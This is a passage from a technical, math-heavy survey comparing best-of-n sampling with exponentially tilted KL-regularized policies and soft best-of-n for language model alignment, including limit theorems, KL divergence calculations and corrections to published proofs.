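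By the identity, best-of-n optimizes log F for every reward function r, but this does not make it optimal for r itself. We can then ask whether log F is a reasonable reward. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds log 50, or 3.9, to log F, while moving from the median to the top adds log 2, or 0.69. Sessa and colleagues attribute best-of-n's emphasis on avoiding bad responses to this asymmetry.

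#### When the choice of transformation stops mattering

Some of these differences fade at high β. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) considers rewards of the form f(u), where u is the reward quantile. It shows that the optimal policy no longer depends on the choice of f, within a class of strictly increasing functions that are finite at u = 1, once the KL penalty is weak enough.

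Roughly, this is because a strong tilt puts nearly all its probability close to u = 1. If f has a finite, positive slope there, it is nearly linear in that region, and a linear change to the reward can be offset by adjusting the strength of the tilt. For instance, u and log u both have slope 1 at u = 1. Tilting log u by n − 1 gives best-of-n, so tilting u by n − 1 should give nearly the same policy. The divergence of best-of-n from this second policy is 0.023 nats for n = 10 and 0.0002 nats for n = 100.

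This doesn't make best-of-n a good approximation to the tilted policy for raw rewards in general. Normally distributed rewards, for example, have no upper limit, so the reward as a function of u goes to infinity as u approaches 1 and is never close to a straight line there.

### Rewards for which the tilt breaks down

For some rewards, the tilted policy is undefined at some values of β because Z is infinite there. Matrenok and colleagues point out that Z is the moment generating function of the reward under π₀, evaluated at β in this notation, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed.

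Take rewards with an exponential distribution of rate 1, so that a response scores above t with probability exp(−t). Then

Z = ∫ exp(βt)·exp(−t) dt = 1/(1−β) for β < 1,

and the integral diverges for β ≥ 1. Below 1, the tilted rewards are again exponential, with mean M = 1/(1−β), and the KL divergence from π₀ is M − 1 − log M. At β = 0.9 this is 6.7 nats, and at β = 0.99 it is 94 nats. At β = 1 and above, the regularized problem has no solution, because policies with larger and larger M keep improving the objective without limit.

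Best-of-n does not have this problem. Its average reward is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or 2.93 for n = 10, and its KL divergence from π₀ is the usual 1.40 nats. The two policies can still be compared at equal KL, since every finite KL divergence corresponds to some β below 1. For best-of-10, β = 0.73. But a β chosen in advance can fail when the rewards are rescaled. If every reward is multiplied by 1.5 and β stays at 0.73, the tilted policy no longer exists, while best-of-10 is unchanged. Taking the square root of every reward instead preserves the ranking and makes the tilted policy exist for every β.

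A real model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so Z is always finite. The problem then becomes that Z is extremely sensitive to a few very high-scoring responses. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1 and β = 10, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of Z would take around 10⁴⁰ samples.

### How each policy spreads KL across prompts

When the same β is used for many prompts, the tilted policy departs further from π₀ on prompts where rewards vary more. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, its KL divergence from π₀ is β²σ²/2, so tripling σ multiplies the divergence by nine. Gui and colleagues note that best-of-n with continuous rewards instead has a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n on every prompt, however much the rewards vary.

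Moving further on such prompts is right if the aim is to maximize average reward for a given average KL. Suppose two prompts are equally common and both have normal rewards, with standard deviations 1 and 3. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats on each. A tilted policy with the same average KL and one shared β has β = 0.857. The table compares these two policies with a tilted policy that uses a separate β for each prompt, chosen so that the KL is 1.84 nats on each. The last column assumes that the true standard deviation is 1 on both prompts and that the reward model has stretched the second prompt's scores threefold.

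| Policy | KL, first prompt | KL, second prompt | Average gain, spread is real | Average gain, spread is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 3.53 | 1.77 |
| Tilted, separate β | 1.84 | 1.84 | 3.83 | 1.92 |
| Tilted, shared β | 0.37 | 3.30 | 4.28 | 1.71 |

If the spread is real, best-of-16 falls 0.75 short of the tilted policy with a shared β. Selecting the wrong responses within each prompt accounts for 0.30 of this gap, and using too much KL on the first prompt and too little on the second accounts for the other 0.45. If the spread is an error, the tilted policy with a shared β does worse than best-of-16, because it uses most of its KL on a prompt where there is no more to gain than on the other.

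A comparison at equal average KL therefore tests two things at once. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces best-of-n with exponential tilting in one experiment, using a single β for all prompts and averaging the KL over the test prompts. A difference between the methods there could come from either source. Converting rewards to quantiles before tilting removes the second source, the variation in KL between prompts, because quantiles are uniform on every prompt and one β then gives the same KL everywhere. Matrenok and colleagues add that the conversion makes values of β comparable between domains.

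### Whether the spacing of rewards carries information

Best-of-n ignores the spacing between rewards, which loses information only if the spacing is meaningful. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Under this assumption, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time. Comparisons within a prompt determine the rewards only up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the tilted policy.

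Large reward gaps are very hard to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the worse response about 7 times in 1,000 when the gap is 5 and about once in 1,000 when it is 7. It takes many comparisons to tell these rates apart, yet at β = 1 the extra 2 units multiply a response's weight by more than 7. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the largest reward. If the Bradley–Terry assumption is wrong, we may learn little from comparisons beyond the order of the responses. Gui and colleagues take this view and treat the reward as known only up to an increasing transformation. The tilted policy then depends on an arbitrary choice of transformation, so failing to match it is not a flaw in best-of-n.

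There is some evidence that the spacing varies between prompts. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, by amounts that differed between prompts, and they called the reward model miscalibrated. But even a perfectly accurate reward would produce points off the diagonal if response quality were not uniformly distributed. The plot therefore shows that a shared β would treat the prompts differently, but not whether that would be a mistake.

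Sriraman and Block make a stronger case for ignoring the spacing by changing the goal to a high *win rate*, the probability that a policy's response beats a fresh draw from π₀, with ties counted as half. They define the reward model's error ε as how often it orders two draws from π₀ differently from the true reward. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as under π₀, so selection can amplify this error at most about n-fold. They use this to prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best worst-case win rate of any method based on samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor.

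The guarantee does not carry over to expected reward. Suppose 1% of responses have a true reward of 100 and the rest have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward model ranks that 1% last but orders the rest correctly, it misorders only about 2% of pairs. Yet the average true reward is below 1 for best-of-16, compared with about 1.5 for π₀. A tilted policy using the same scores would fail too. A reward model trained to predict the true values would have a huge squared error if it made this mistake, but the mistake would barely lower its ranking accuracy.

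The spacing between scores should be most trustworthy when the score is a direct measurement, such as the share of tests a program passes. Matrenok and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems with this reward. Their method reached an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO (direct preference optimization), which used only the information about which of two programs scored higher. They argue that converting rewards to preferences discards the absolute signal. However, their own method also discards the spacing, because it replaces each pass rate with its quantile, and REBEL, a method that fits the raw differences between rewards, reached only 26.1%. The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison is a poor test of spacing alone, but it provides no evidence that keeping the raw differences helped.

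## Limit theorems for long sequences

The distance between best-of-n and the tilted policy depends on the shape of the reward distribution, but that shape may matter less for long responses. If every token contributes a little to the reward, the total is a sum of many small terms, which behaves predictably whatever the individual terms look like. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that the two policies become equivalent, in a weaker sense than the word suggests, as the sequence length m goes to infinity.

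### Independent tokens and a reward that adds up

In their model, π₀ draws m tokens independently from one distribution p, and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards:

π₀(y) = p(y₁)·…·p(yₘ) and r(y) = r(y₁) + … + r(yₘ).

For a sequence of m tokens, the KL budget is mδ nats, or δ nats per token, and the number of samples is n = exp(mδ).

The tilted policy stays simple in this model. The exponential of a sum is a product, so πᵦ also draws its tokens independently, each from

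pᵦ(a) = p(a)·exp(β r(a))/z, where z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The tokens are independent, so their KL divergences add, giving KL(πᵦ‖π₀) = m·KL(pᵦ‖p). With a total budget of mδ, KL(pᵦ‖p) = δ, so β is the same for every m.

Best-of-n does not keep the tokens independent. Yang and colleagues show this with three tokens, top, middle and bottom, which have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards log 6, log 2 and 0. When best-of-2 is applied to two-token responses, the first token is the top one with probability 209/625, or 0.334, and so is the second. If the two were independent, both would be top tokens with probability (209/625)², or 0.112, but the actual probability is 49/625, or 0.078. It cannot reach 0.112 because a response of two top tokens has probability 0.04 under π₀, and best-of-2 can at most double that.

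The order of the tokens still doesn't matter, since swapping two of them changes neither the probability under π₀ nor the reward. In long responses, the dependence between any few positions also fades. Given its total reward, a best-of-n response is distributed like a response from π₀ with that reward. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) covers this kind of conditioning with the Gibbs conditioning principle. If we condition on the token frequencies of a long random sequence falling in a convex set of distributions that excludes p, the distribution of a single token converges in KL divergence to the member of the set closest to p. If the set contains the distributions with at least a certain average reward, the closest member is a tilted one. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) recalls that any fixed number of terms also become independent in the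 limit when we condition on a fixed average. So the first ten tokens of a very long best-of-n response should look like ten independent draws from pᵦ, although weak dependence remains across the whole response.

### Why the token frequencies agree

The proof uses the *type* of a response, which is the list of its token frequencies. The type determines the reward, and all responses of one type are equally likely under π₀. With K tokens in the vocabulary, there are at most (m+1)ᴷ types, so the number of types grows much more slowly than exponentially in m.

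A long response from π₀ usually has a type close to p. Sanov's theorem gives the probability of an exception: the chance that the type falls in some set of distributions is roughly exp(−mD), where D is the KL divergence from p of the closest distribution in the set. ("Roughly" means up to factors that grow or shrink more slowly than an exponential.)

Let s be the average reward per token under pᵦ, and let D(t) be the smallest KL divergence from p at which a token distribution can have an average reward of t. For t above p's own average, the tilted distributions achieve this minimum, so D(s) = δ. Among n = exp(mδ) draws, the expected number that average at least t per token is then roughly

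exp(m(δ − D(t))).

If t is above s, the exponent is negative and there is almost certainly no such draw. If t is below s, there are exponentially many, so best-of-n almost never selects a response that averages only t. The average reward per token of the selected response therefore converges to s.

The type converges too. Suppose another type λ has the same average reward s. The equal-reward form of the KL identity gives KL(λ‖p) = δ + KL(λ‖pᵦ), so the expected number of draws of type λ is roughly exp(−m·KL(λ‖pᵦ)), which goes to zero unless λ is close to pᵦ. (One inequality in the published proof is wrong. For types with rewards above s, it assigns a tiny probability to the event that no other draw scores higher, when this event is almost certain. The conclusion survives, because such types are already too rare to appear among the n draws.)

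The last step goes from rewards to distributions. Best-of-n has a KL divergence from π₀ of at most log n = mδ, so it stays within the budget, and its divergence from the tilted policy is at most β times its shortfall in total reward. The shortfall per token goes to zero and β is fixed, so

(1/m)·KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) → 0.

#### A small example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with the same three tokens, m = 10 and δ = 0.11, which gives n = exp(1.1) ≈ 3. They plot the average token frequencies of best-of-3 and call them "remarkably close" to those of the tilted policy. A direct calculation over all 66 types gives a less flattering picture:

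| Policy | Top | Middle | Bottom | Reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Tilted, KL of 1.10 nats | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1.01 |
| Tilted, KL of 0.43 nats | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Best-of-3 gets only a little more than halfway from the reference policy to the tilted policy with the full budget. Most of the gap comes from the convention n = exp(mδ), which matches best-of-3 to a budget of 1.1 nats even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.43 nats. The last row shows the tilted policy with a budget of 0.43 nats, and its frequencies are within about 0.02 of best-of-3's. The divergence of best-of-3 from the tilted policy is 0.28 nats when the tilted policy has the full budget and 0.09 nats when it has the smaller one.

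### Sequences with memory

Real tokens depend on the tokens before them. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to Markov sequences, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The state of the chain is this recent context, and a matrix P holds the probability P_ab of moving from state a to state b. The chain must be able to reach every state from every other, and it must not cycle with a fixed period. The reward is the sum of a term r_ab for each transition from a to b, which can include a penalty for repeating a word.

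To tilt the chain, they multiply each entry of P by the exponential of its reward:

G_ab = P_ab·exp(β r_ab).

The rows of G no longer sum to 1, so G is not a transition matrix. Simply rescaling each row would be a mistake, because it would ignore where a transition leads. The right correction uses the leading eigenvalue λ of G and its eigenvector h, which satisfy Gh = λh. Far from the end of a long response, the tilted policy moves from a to b with probability

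G_ab·h_b/(λ·h_a).

The entry h_b measures how much reward-weighted probability lies ahead of state b, compared with other states. Near the end of the response, less text remains, so the transition probabilities increasingly differ from this formula.

For example, let π₀ generate H's and T's by flipping a fair coin, and give one point each time an H follows an H. With β = log 4, the matrix G has the entry 2 for H to H and 0.5 everywhere else, and λ is 2.15. The tilted policy moves from H to H with probability 0.93 and from T to H with probability 0.77, both up from 0.5, although moving from T to H earns no points itself. Rewarded pairs make up 85% of the transitions, compared with 25% under π₀, and the KL divergence from π₀ is 0.41 nats per token.

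The rest of the proof follows the earlier one, with transitions in place of tokens. Instead of Sanov's theorem it uses a Markov version, which gives the probability that the observed transition frequencies look like those of a different chain. If that chain moves from i to j with probability b_ij and spends a fraction θ_i of its time in state i, the probability is roughly exp(−mD) with

D = Σ θ_i·b_ij·log( b_ij/P_ij ).

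The frequencies must balance, meaning that the chain enters each state as often as it leaves it. Minimizing D over all chains with average reward t gives the Markov counterpart of D(t). The best of exp(mδ) draws then reaches the largest average reward whose D is at most δ, which is also the tilted policy's average reward s. The divergence between the two policies, per token, is in the limit no larger than

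δ − βs + log λ,

and Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that this is zero. In the coin example, 0.414 − 1.386 × 0.852 + 0.766 is indeed zero up to rounding. Memory within a fixed window therefore does not break the equivalence.

### The total divergence grows

Both theorems concern the divergence divided by m. Yang and colleagues also describe the undivided divergence as "vanishingly small", and before stating their theorem they say it tends to zero. This doesn't follow from their theorem, because a divergence that grows with m can still tend to zero when divided by m. For example, suppose we change the tilted policy for the three tokens so that the first √m tokens are always the top one. At m = 10,000, this fixes the first 100 tokens, and the divergence from the tilted policy is about 94 nats. The divergence per token is under 0.01 nats and goes to zero as m grows.

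For best-of-n with n = exp(mδ), the total divergence should grow like ½·log m. This rate comes from the calculation below, not from a published theorem. It does not seem to appear in the alignment literature, but the calculation uses standard tools.

Both policies' weights depend only on the reward (with ties broken at random), so the divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their distributions of total reward. These distributions are easy to describe when tokens are independent.

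Under the tilted policy, the total reward is a sum of m independent terms, each with mean s and variance v. It is approximately normal with mean ms and standard deviation √(mv), so its density near the mean is about 1/√(2πmv).

Under best-of-n, the total reward is the maximum of n sums. For this we need a sharper estimate than Sanov's theorem. Gantert and Höfelsauer (2018), in *Large deviations for the maximum of a branching random walk*, quote the standard one, in which the exponential comes with a factor of a constant over √m. Written out near the level ms, the chance that a draw from π₀ has a total reward above ms + x is about

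exp(−mδ − βx)/(β√(2πmv)).

Multiplying by n = exp(mδ) gives the expected number of draws above that level:

exp(−βx)/(β√(2πmv)).

This number equals 1 when x = −(1/β)·log(β√(2πmv)), and it changes by a factor of e each time x moves by 1/β. The best draw is therefore within a few multiples of 1/β of this value. Its position follows a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit law for maxima, with a width that does not depend on m. The typical best-of-n reward is below the tilted policy's average reward by (log m)/(2β) plus a constant.

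Two results on maxima agree with this. For normal rewards, it follows from the classical formula for the maximum of n normal variables, which Mikosch and Yslas (2019) give in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*. *New type of extreme value statistics* also finds a Gumbel law of constant width for the extreme value among 2ᴺ random energies.

The best-of-n density has a fixed shape, so its logarithm averages log β − 1.58 under best-of-n, whatever m is. The logarithm of the tilted density is about −½·log(2πmv) in the same region. Subtracting gives

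KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) ≈ ½·log m + log(β√v) − 0.66.

(If all token rewards are multiples of a common unit, the constant changes but the ½·log m stays.) In the three-token model with δ = 0.11, β is 0.71 and v is 0.45, so the last two terms come to −1.40:

| m | n | Total divergence (nats) | Divergence per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 × 10⁴ | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.1 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴⁷⁸ | 3.2 | 0.0003 |

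The per-token column matches the theorem, but the total keeps rising. Changing β would not stop this, because at any fixed β the total reward varies by an amount of order √m under the tilted policy but not under best-of-n.

The two policies become easier to tell apart by total reward as responses get longer. At m = 10,000, the reward of a single response is usually enough to guess which policy generated it. About 98% of best-of-n responses have a total reward within 5 points of the best-of-n average, but only about 6% of the tilted policy's responses do, because their rewards have a standard deviation of 67 points.

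The growth is very slow, though. Since log n = mδ, the term ½·log m equals ½·log log n plus a constant. For normal rewards, the total divergence is only about 1 nat at a million samples.

### Rare outcomes

Under the tilted policy, the chance that the average reward per token is near some t other than s is roughly exp(−m·J(t)). The rate function J(t) is the KL divergence from pᵦ of the tilted token distribution with average reward t. Yang and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n has the same rate function.

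This appears to be false, and results already in print are enough to show it, although the papers concerned don't discuss the conjecture. For t above s, the chance that at least one of n draws reaches t is roughly n times the chance for a single draw. The rate for best-of-n is therefore D(t) − δ. Writing out the definitions gives

D(t) − δ = J(t) + β(t − s),

which is larger than J(t), so unusually good responses are rarer under best-of-n. For t below s, every one of the n draws must score badly. The chance of that is roughly exp(−exp(m(δ − D(t)))), which shrinks so fast that the rate is infinite, while J(t) is finite for any average reward between the lowest and the highest token reward.

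Gantert and Höfelsauer prove both rates in a different setting. They study the largest of a set of independent random walks, one for each particle in a population where every particle has a random number of children. If each particle has exactly k children, there are kᵐ walks after m generations, and the largest is the total reward of best-of-n with δ = log k. Their theorem therefore directly contradicts the conjecture for δ = log 2, log 3 and so on, as long as the budget is small enough for a tilted policy to use it all. Balasundaram and Rameshwar derive matching bounds on both tails for Markov sequences, as a step towards their equivalence theorem.

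The difference is already large at moderate lengths. In the three-token model with m = 100 and δ = 0.11, the tilted policy's reward averages 1.01 per token. It is more than 0.1 below that average in about 7% of responses and more than 0.1 above it in another 7%. With best-of-n, about 45 of the 60,000 draws are expected to exceed the lower threshold, so the chance that none does is below 10⁻¹⁸. The chance that any draw exceeds the upper threshold is about 2 in 100,000. The equivalence theorem applies to typical responses, so the two policies are not interchangeable for someone worried about occasional very bad ones.

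### How much the assumptions matter

The additive reward is a strong assumption, because reward models score a whole response, and one wrong step can ruin a proof however good the rest is. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the convexity of D(t) in their proof, which follows from additivity when tokens are independent or Markov.

Without it, the equivalence can fail even per token. Suppose a grader gives a response of length m either 0, 0.2m or m points, and that under π₀ the two higher scores have probabilities exp(−0.1m) and exp(−0.2m). With n = exp(0.15m) samples, best-of-n almost always finds a response worth 0.2m points and almost never one worth m. A tilted policy with the same KL budget of 0.15m nats returns a full-score response about 75% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. It averages 0.75 points per token, compared with 0.2 for best-of-n. The divergence between the policies is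 about 0.06 nats per token however long the response is. Best-of-n usually returns a partial success because those are easier to find, whereas the tilted policy can mix failures with complete successes. Tasks where a full solution is worth much more than a partial one may resemble this example more than a reward summed over tokens.

The size of the vocabulary is a smaller problem. With 50,000 tokens and m = 1,000 there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ types, so a proof that sums a bound over every type gives no useful bound at that length. The count is far larger for Markov sequences with long contexts. However, this is mostly a weakness of the method of proof. Calculating the total divergence requires only the distribution of the total reward, which can approach its limiting shape at much shorter lengths than the token frequencies do.

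The number of samples is the most unrealistic part of these limit theorems. At 0.11 nats per token, a 500-token response requires exp(55), or about 8 × 10²³, samples. Best-of-64 on the same response has a total budget of log 64 nats, or about 0.008 nats per token. If n stays fixed while the sequence length m grows, the per-token result becomes trivial, because both policies stay within log n nats of π₀ in total.

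In the additive model with n fixed, the total reward under π₀ becomes approximately normal as m grows, by the central limit theorem. The total divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy at equal KL then approaches the value found earlier for normal rewards, which is 0.23 nats for n = 10.

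## Soft best-of-n and other interpolations

As n grows, best-of-n puts more probability on the top-scoring responses, so it does not get closer to the tilted policy for a fixed β. Soft best-of-n fixes this by changing only the last step. It still draws n responses from π₀, but then picks one at random, with higher-reward responses more likely to be chosen.

### The procedure

Let λ = 1/β be the selection temperature and w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ) the weight of a response. The average weight under π₀ is Z, the normalizer of the tilted policy. Soft best-of-n works as follows:

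1. Draw y₁, …, yₙ independently from π₀.
2. Compute the weights w(y₁), …, w(yₙ).
3. Return yᵢ with probability w(yᵢ)/(w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ)).

If λ = 1 and three draws have rewards 0, 1 and 2, their weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the procedure returns them with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Best-of-3 would always return the third.

The name "soft best-of-n" comes from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, but statisticians have long used the same procedure, called sampling-importance resampling, to draw from distributions they can evaluate but not sample directly.

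Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive the selection rule from an optimization problem. The rule assigns the n draws probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ that maximize the expected reward plus λ times the entropy of P. This entropy equals log n minus the KL divergence of P from the uniform distribution, so the problem is the same KL-regularized one, with the n draws replacing π₀. Soft best-of-n is therefore the exact tilted policy for the sample, and all its error comes from that replacement.

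### The closed form

Write Sₙ for the distribution of the returned response. To find Sₙ(y), suppose first that y₁ is the winner. The probability that y₁ = y is π₀(y), and the probability that it then wins is the average of w(y)/(w(y) + w(Y₂) + … + w(Yₙ)) over the other draws. Each of the n positions is equally likely to hold the winner, so

Sₙ(y) = π₀(y)·w(y)·E[ n / ( w(y) + w(Y₂) + … + w(Yₙ) ) ].

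The tilted policy returns y with probability π₀(y)·w(y)/Z. Soft best-of-n replaces 1/Z with the expected reciprocal of an average of n weights, one of which is always w(y). A large w(y) raises this average, so soft best-of-n returns responses with large weights less often than the tilted policy does.

The function 1/x is convex, so the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average (Jensen's inequality). This gives a lower bound with no expectation left to compute:

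Sₙ(y) ≥ π₀(y)·w(y)·n / ( w(y) + (n−1)·Z ).

### What happens at the extremes

As λ → 0, the largest weight becomes much larger than the others, and soft best-of-n becomes best-of-n with ties broken at random. As λ → ∞, all weights approach 1, so the choice among the draws becomes uniform and the output follows π₀. If λ stays fixed and n → ∞, the average weight in the denominator converges to Z, provided Z is finite, and Sₙ converges to the tilted policy. Taking both λ → 0 and n → ∞, in either order, leaves only the top-scoring responses.

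The temperature λ sets the target, and n determines how close the procedure gets to it. As with best-of-n, the weight Sₙ(y)/π₀(y) is at most n. If the target makes some responses 1,000 times as likely as they are under π₀, 16 samples cannot achieve that at any temperature.

### Soft best-of-n as best-of-n with noisy rewards

Aminian and colleagues describe another way to make the random choice. It adds independent noise λGᵢ to each reward, where Gᵢ has the standard Gumbel distribution, P(G ≤ g) = exp(−exp(−g)), and returns the response with the highest noisy reward.

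Maximizing r(yᵢ)/λ + Gᵢ is the same as minimizing exp(−Gᵢ)/w(yᵢ). Since exp(−Gᵢ) is exponentially distributed with rate 1, exp(−Gᵢ)/w(yᵢ) is exponentially distributed with rate w(yᵢ). Among several independent exponential variables, the i-th is the smallest with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of the rates, so this procedure is the same as the selection rule above.

This also explains why large samples lead to the tilted policy. With many draws, the winner must have a very high noisy reward. The probability that the noisy reward of response y reaches a high level t is about exp(−(t − r(y))/λ), which equals w(y)·exp(−t/λ). The second factor is the same for every response, so the winner is y with probability proportional to π₀(y)·w(y). The argument requires the noise to have a heavier upper tail than the reward. With exponential rewards of rate 1 and β > 1, the reward has the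 heavier tail, and this is one of the cases where the tilted policy does not exist.

#### How far it moves from π₀

For rewards between 0 and Rmax, Aminian and colleagues prove that

KL(Sₙ‖π₀) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βRmax)) ).

The bound follows because every competing draw has at least exp(−βRmax) times the weight of y, so y is selected with probability at most 1/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−βRmax)). The ratio Sₙ(y)/π₀(y) is at most n times this bound, and the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm.

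The bound is 0 at β = 0, approaches log n as β → ∞, and approaches βRmax as n → ∞. It can be very loose because it uses only the range of the rewards. With rewards uniform on [0, 1], β = 1 and n = 16, the bound is 0.90 nats, while the tilted policy is 0.04 nats from π₀.

Aminian and colleagues note that the log n limit of their bound is weaker than the known bound for best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n. The Gumbel view can be used to prove the stronger bound for soft best-of-n at every temperature. If each response is paired with its noise, soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n on these pairs. Their noisy rewards never tie, so the selected pair has a KL divergence of exactly log n − (n−1)/n from a fresh pair. Discarding the noise cannot increase the divergence, so the bound also holds for the response alone. At n = 16, it is tighter than theirs once βRmax exceeds about 2.3.

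### How quickly it approaches the tilted policy

The main theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* is

KL(πᵦ‖Sₙ) ≤ log( 1 + CV²/n ),

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights, their standard deviation under π₀ divided by their mean Z. The tilted policy comes first in this divergence, whereas it came second in earlier sections. The two directions nearly agree when the policies are very close.

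For the proof, divide πᵦ(y) by the lower bound on Sₙ(y):

πᵦ(y)/Sₙ(y) ≤ 1 + ( w(y)/Z − 1 )/n.

The KL divergence is the average under πᵦ of the logarithm of the left side. The logarithm is concave, so this average is at most the logarithm of the average of the right side. The average of w(y)/Z under πᵦ is E[w²]/Z², where E is the average under π₀. This equals 1 + CV², so the KL divergence is at most log(1 + CV²/n).

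For rewards in [0, 1], the weights lie between 1 and c = exp(β), and CV² is at most (c−1)²/(4c) whatever the reward distribution. This is no more than (c−1)/4. The divergence is therefore at most ε whenever exp(β) ≤ 1 + 4nε, or

λ ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε).

With ε = 0.01, the condition allows β up to 1.27 for n = 64 and up to 3.7 for n = 1,000. At β = 10, it requires about 550,000 samples.

These are worst-case numbers. At β = 10, the worst case is a reward of 1 for one response in 22,000 and 0 for the rest, and the tilted policy then returns the rare response half the time. For rewards uniform on [0, 1], CV² is (β/2)·coth(β/2) − 1, which is 4.0 at β = 10, so 400 samples guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01 nats. For normal rewards, CV² is exp(β²σ²) − 1. It equals 15.5 when the tilted policy has the same KL divergence as best-of-10, so the same guarantee takes about 1,550 samples.

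#### The true rate is 1/n², not 1/n

In its May 2025 version, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims that the 1/n rate cannot be improved in general. It incorrectly states that the KL divergence in a two-response example is CV²/n up to smaller terms. It also states an incorrect theorem that the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at least a constant divided by √(n−1).

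A small case of the paper's own example is enough to check this. Let π₀ give two responses with probability 0.5 each, with weights 3 and 1, so that the tilted policy returns the better one with probability 0.75. Then Z = 2, E[w²] = 5 and CV² = 0.25. For n = 2, both draws are the better response with probability 0.25, and the draws differ with probability 0.5, in which case the better one wins 3 times in 4. Soft best-of-2 therefore returns it with probability 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. The same calculation for larger n gives:

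| n | Probability of the better response | KL(πᵦ‖Sₙ), exact (nats) | CV²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.0077 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0.738 | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

Each doubling of n roughly halves the error in the probability and divides the KL divergence by a little over four. By n = 16, the claimed value is about 40 times too large.

The mistake is in how the paper approximates the closed form. The average of 1/(w(y) + w(Y₂) + … + w(Yₙ)) depends on the variance of the sum as well as its mean. The paper treats the variance term as being of order 1/n² in the final probabilities, when it is of order 1/n. Without that term, the probabilities don't add up to 1. In the example with n = 8, they are 0.706 and 0.267, and the missing 0.027 produces a spurious KL divergence of about the same size. The upper bound log(1 + CV²/n) is loose for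 the same reason, because its proof uses this approximation as a lower bound on Sₙ. The bound is still correct, but it falls more slowly than the true divergence as n grows.

Keeping the variance term gives, for bounded rewards and large n,

Sₙ(y)/πᵦ(y) ≈ 1 − ( w(y)/Z − a )/n,

where a is the average of w/Z under πᵦ. The probabilities now sum to 1, and expanding the logarithm gives

KL(πᵦ‖Sₙ) ≈ V/(2n²),

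where V is the variance of w/Z under πᵦ. In the example V = 0.1875, and the formula gives 0.00037 nats at n = 16, against an exact value of 0.00039.

The theorem about total variation contradicts the paper's own lower bound on Sₙ. That bound implies that πᵦ(y) − Sₙ(y) is at most πᵦ(y)·(w(y)/Z − 1)/n. Adding up the positive differences gives a total variation distance of order 1/n, which eventually falls below any positive constant divided by √(n−1). (The published proof replaces a term larger than 1 with one smaller than 1.)

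When the tilt is strong, the faster rate may appear only at large n, because V involves the third moment of the weights. For the normal rewards above, V/2 is about 2,100, so the proven 1/n bound is smaller than V/(2n²), and therefore more useful, until n is about 140.

#### The error in reward

For rewards in [0, 1], the same paper proves that soft best-of-n's expected reward falls short of the tilted policy's by at most a fraction M/(M + n), where M = exp(β)/Z − 1. This follows from the lower bound on Sₙ, since soft best-of-n gives every response at least n/(M + n) times its probability under πᵦ. Here the true shortfall also shrinks as 1/n. If the two responses above have rewards 1 and 0, then M = 0.5, and at n = 16 the bound is 3.0% and the true shortfall is 1.6%.

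Soft best-of-n can have a reward error of order 1/n but a KL divergence from the tilted policy of order 1/n² because it also stays slightly closer to π₀ than the tilted policy does. In the KL-regularized objective, the lower reward and the lower penalty nearly cancel, leaving a shortfall of λ·KL(Sₙ‖πᵦ), which is of order 1/n². Most of the error therefore amounts to tilting a little too weakly. With only two possible responses, this accounts for all of the error. For example, if their rewards are 1 and 0, soft best-of-n with n = 8 and a target of β = 1.10 is exactly the tilted policy with β = 0.97. With more possible responses, the shape of the distribution also differs slightly, although soft best-of-n stays near the frontier in the paper's three-response example.

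A different selection rule can also remove the leading error without extra samples. In 2003, Skare, Bølviken and Holden proposed that sampling-importance resampling select draw i with probability proportional to its weight divided by the sum of the other draws' weights. Leaving out the draw's own weight compensates for heavily weighted responses increasing their own denominators. In the two-response example with n = 4, this raises the probability of returning the better response from 0.694 to 0.752, against a target of 0.75.

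### The cost for long sequences

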